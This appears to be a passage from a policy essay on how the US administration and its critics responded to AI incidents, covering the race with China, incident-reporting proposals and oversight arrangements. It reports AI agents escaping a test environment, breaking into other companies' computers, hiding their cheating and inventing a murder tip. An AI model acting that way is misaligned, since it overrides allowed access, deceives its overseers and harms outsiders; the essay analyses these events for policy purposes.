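The administration has a serious argument for holding back. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", because coming second increases both known and unknown risks, particularly from America's adversaries. He said being first would make those risks easier to deal with, though he did not claim that advanced AI is safe.

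Several arguments support his position. The country that builds a dangerous capability first can learn to defend against it before anyone else has it, and is less likely to learn about it from an attack. The June order is meant to use that advantage by giving hospitals, banks and utilities early access to the best American models so that they can repair their systems. The leading country also has more influence over how others build and test AI. And if the United States slowed down alone, others would keep building, so a system that escaped control might come from a laboratory that American officials can neither inspect nor advise.

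In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson made the case more bluntly, saying that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", and that this would threaten every American. Trump thinks that a slowdown could help Chinese companies and that federal law enforcement can handle people who misuse AI. Klare traces this outlook to the 2025 Action Plan, which treated AI as a race for global dominance.

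The weak point is the assumption that a lead in AI reduces every kind of risk. A lead clearly helps against a rival's weapons, but it may not help against a country's own misaligned systems, because the leading country is the first to encounter new ways for AI to fail. The July break-in happened to a leading American company, during a test of a model more capable than any it had released.

Suppose, for illustration, that a careful American project has a 2 per cent chance of losing control of its system and a less careful Chinese project has a 6 per cent chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one project loses control is about 7.9 per cent. If the Americans hurry and their own risk rises to 4 per cent, the combined risk rises to about 9.8 per cent. The American lead would then have to cut the Chinese risk to about 4 per cent to bring the combined risk back to 7.9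 per cent. This could happen if, for instance, Chinese developers copied American safety methods or could not get enough chips to continue. But the Chinese risk could also rise if fear of falling behind made those developers careless. Clayton's view therefore depends on how an American lead would affect the Chinese risk, and a belief that American developers are more careful is not enough to establish it.

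His argument is also strongest against a long pause by one country. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pause the development of advanced systems and ban superintelligent AI, which would plainly slow the United States down relative to China unless China did the same. Reporting an incident within a week takes a company only a few days of paperwork. The administration seems to accept this, since it has demanded reports from companies while insisting that America must stay ahead. Its remaining objection to the reporting bill would have to be that Congress might add heavier burdens, which is roughly what Michael fears.

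### Critics who wanted firmer federal action

In their CNAS article, Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan agree with the administration that AI is a national security matter and conclude that Washington should do much more. They call alignment an unsolved scientific problem that more money and engineers alone may not solve quickly.

They proposed four kinds of action less than a week after OpenAI's disclosure:

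- The government should bring AI companies together to plan how alignment research can keep up with capabilities. Antitrust officials could promise not to treat honest cooperation on alignment as collusion, and Congress could extend a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information to cover misalignment.
- The White House should extend the June order to models that companies use only internally, which in early 2026 were about two months ahead of those on sale.
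- Companies should have to report incidents, including incidents with internal models, and explain how they monitor for them.
- Congress should raise CAISI's annual budget to between $59 million and $100 million.

The second and third proposals would have covered the model that escaped in July. The first is the only proposal in the Washington debate that deals mainly with why models misbehave. By December the administration had adopted part of the third, the demand for prompt reports, but no law required them.

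Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, studies how hostile states and terrorists use AI. In *When It Comes to AI, Why Is 'Out of Control' the Goal?* (2026), published in The National Interest, she blames the company for the break-in. She argues that people made each of the choices that led to it, including reducing the model's safety limits for the test, designing the environment it escaped from, and giving it a tool that could reach the internet. She thinks that AI companies "feign helplessness" when they describe such events as things that happened to them, and that stronger federal oversight could help security keep pace with innovation.

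She is right that a regulator can examine every one of those decisions. Her account explains how the agents were able to get out, and a more secure test environment would have contained them. It explains less well why they tried to leave. Nobody at OpenAI decided that the agents should break into another company or hide their cheating, and Scanlon and Egan think nobody yet knows how to train that tendency out reliably. An inspector following her account would check security and permissions, while one following theirs would study what the model had learned. A sensible programme would do both, starting with security and permissions because engineers already know how to fix them.

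In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Amos Toh (2026) of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, calls on Congress to examine systemic failures with a view to meaningful regulation. Congress could then look beyond a single company and investigate why OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents both got into other people's computers, even though the companies had different models and different faults in their test environments.

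### Whether the security frame helped

The administration presented AI as a security matter both before and after the break-in, but its measures changed. The June order did not mention AI systems that act on their own, but the September accord and the task force's work in October both covered them. The incidents are the most likely reason for the change, because the security framing stayed the same throughout. Pressure from inside the industry may have contributed. In August more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Meta and other companies asked the federal government to help build the tools to deliberately slow AI development, and in September the head of Anthropic asked companies to slow down.

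The national security frame did influence who took charge. Trump gave the subject to his intelligence chief and put the Pentagon's chief technology officer in charge of designing the reporting system. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI* cites a *Washington Post* report that intelligence agencies had wanted a larger role in evaluating models. Leicht's prediction that a few security officials would gain power over AI therefore looks more plausible than it did in August. The arrangement is not purely military, though, since another vice chair is the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers.

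It also seems to have influenced which problems got the strongest tools. Prosecutors have a mandate and existing laws to use against criminals and foreign agents, while a company whose model misbehaves faces a warning, a voluntary accord and a form to fill in. The only effort to find research money in these measures is in the June order, and it is for tools that find flaws in software. This amounts to partial redirection, since officials noticed misalignment and asked companies to deal with it but reserved their own powers for misuse.

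Presenting the problem as something other than a national security threat might not have worked better. Hawley prefers to treat agents as products and make companies liable for them, but Congress had not passed a law doing that either. Senate Democrats freely used the language of security. When Chuck Schumer demanded a classified briefing in September, he asked about the testing of frontier models, as well as Chinese access to chips and cyberattacks on American infrastructure.

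Several things will remain unclear until at least February. The task force has said that it will cover "model control", but that chapter could recommend research into how models acquire the wrong goals or security measures such as better passwords. Trump may keep the report secret. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether they are obeying the demand for prompt disclosure, because a month without reports could mean that there were no incidents or that companies did not report them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whom CNAS cites, points out that companies feel more pressure to disclose an incident when it harms outsiders, and can keep other incidents secret.

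Even a rising count would be hard to interpret. Anthropic's list grew because it searched more records, so the company that checks most carefully may appear to have the worst record. To judge whether a company's models were improving, officials would need to know how many tests it ran and how closely it watched them. Anthropic says it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, and only figures like these would show whether the change worked.

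The new Democratic majorities in Congress could demand such figures. Engadget expects them to investigate AI companies and suggests that the companies' closeness to Trump could look bad when they do. Hearings about the companies' efforts to please Trump would be popular with Democratic voters but could leave the committees little time to ask why a model invented a murder tip.
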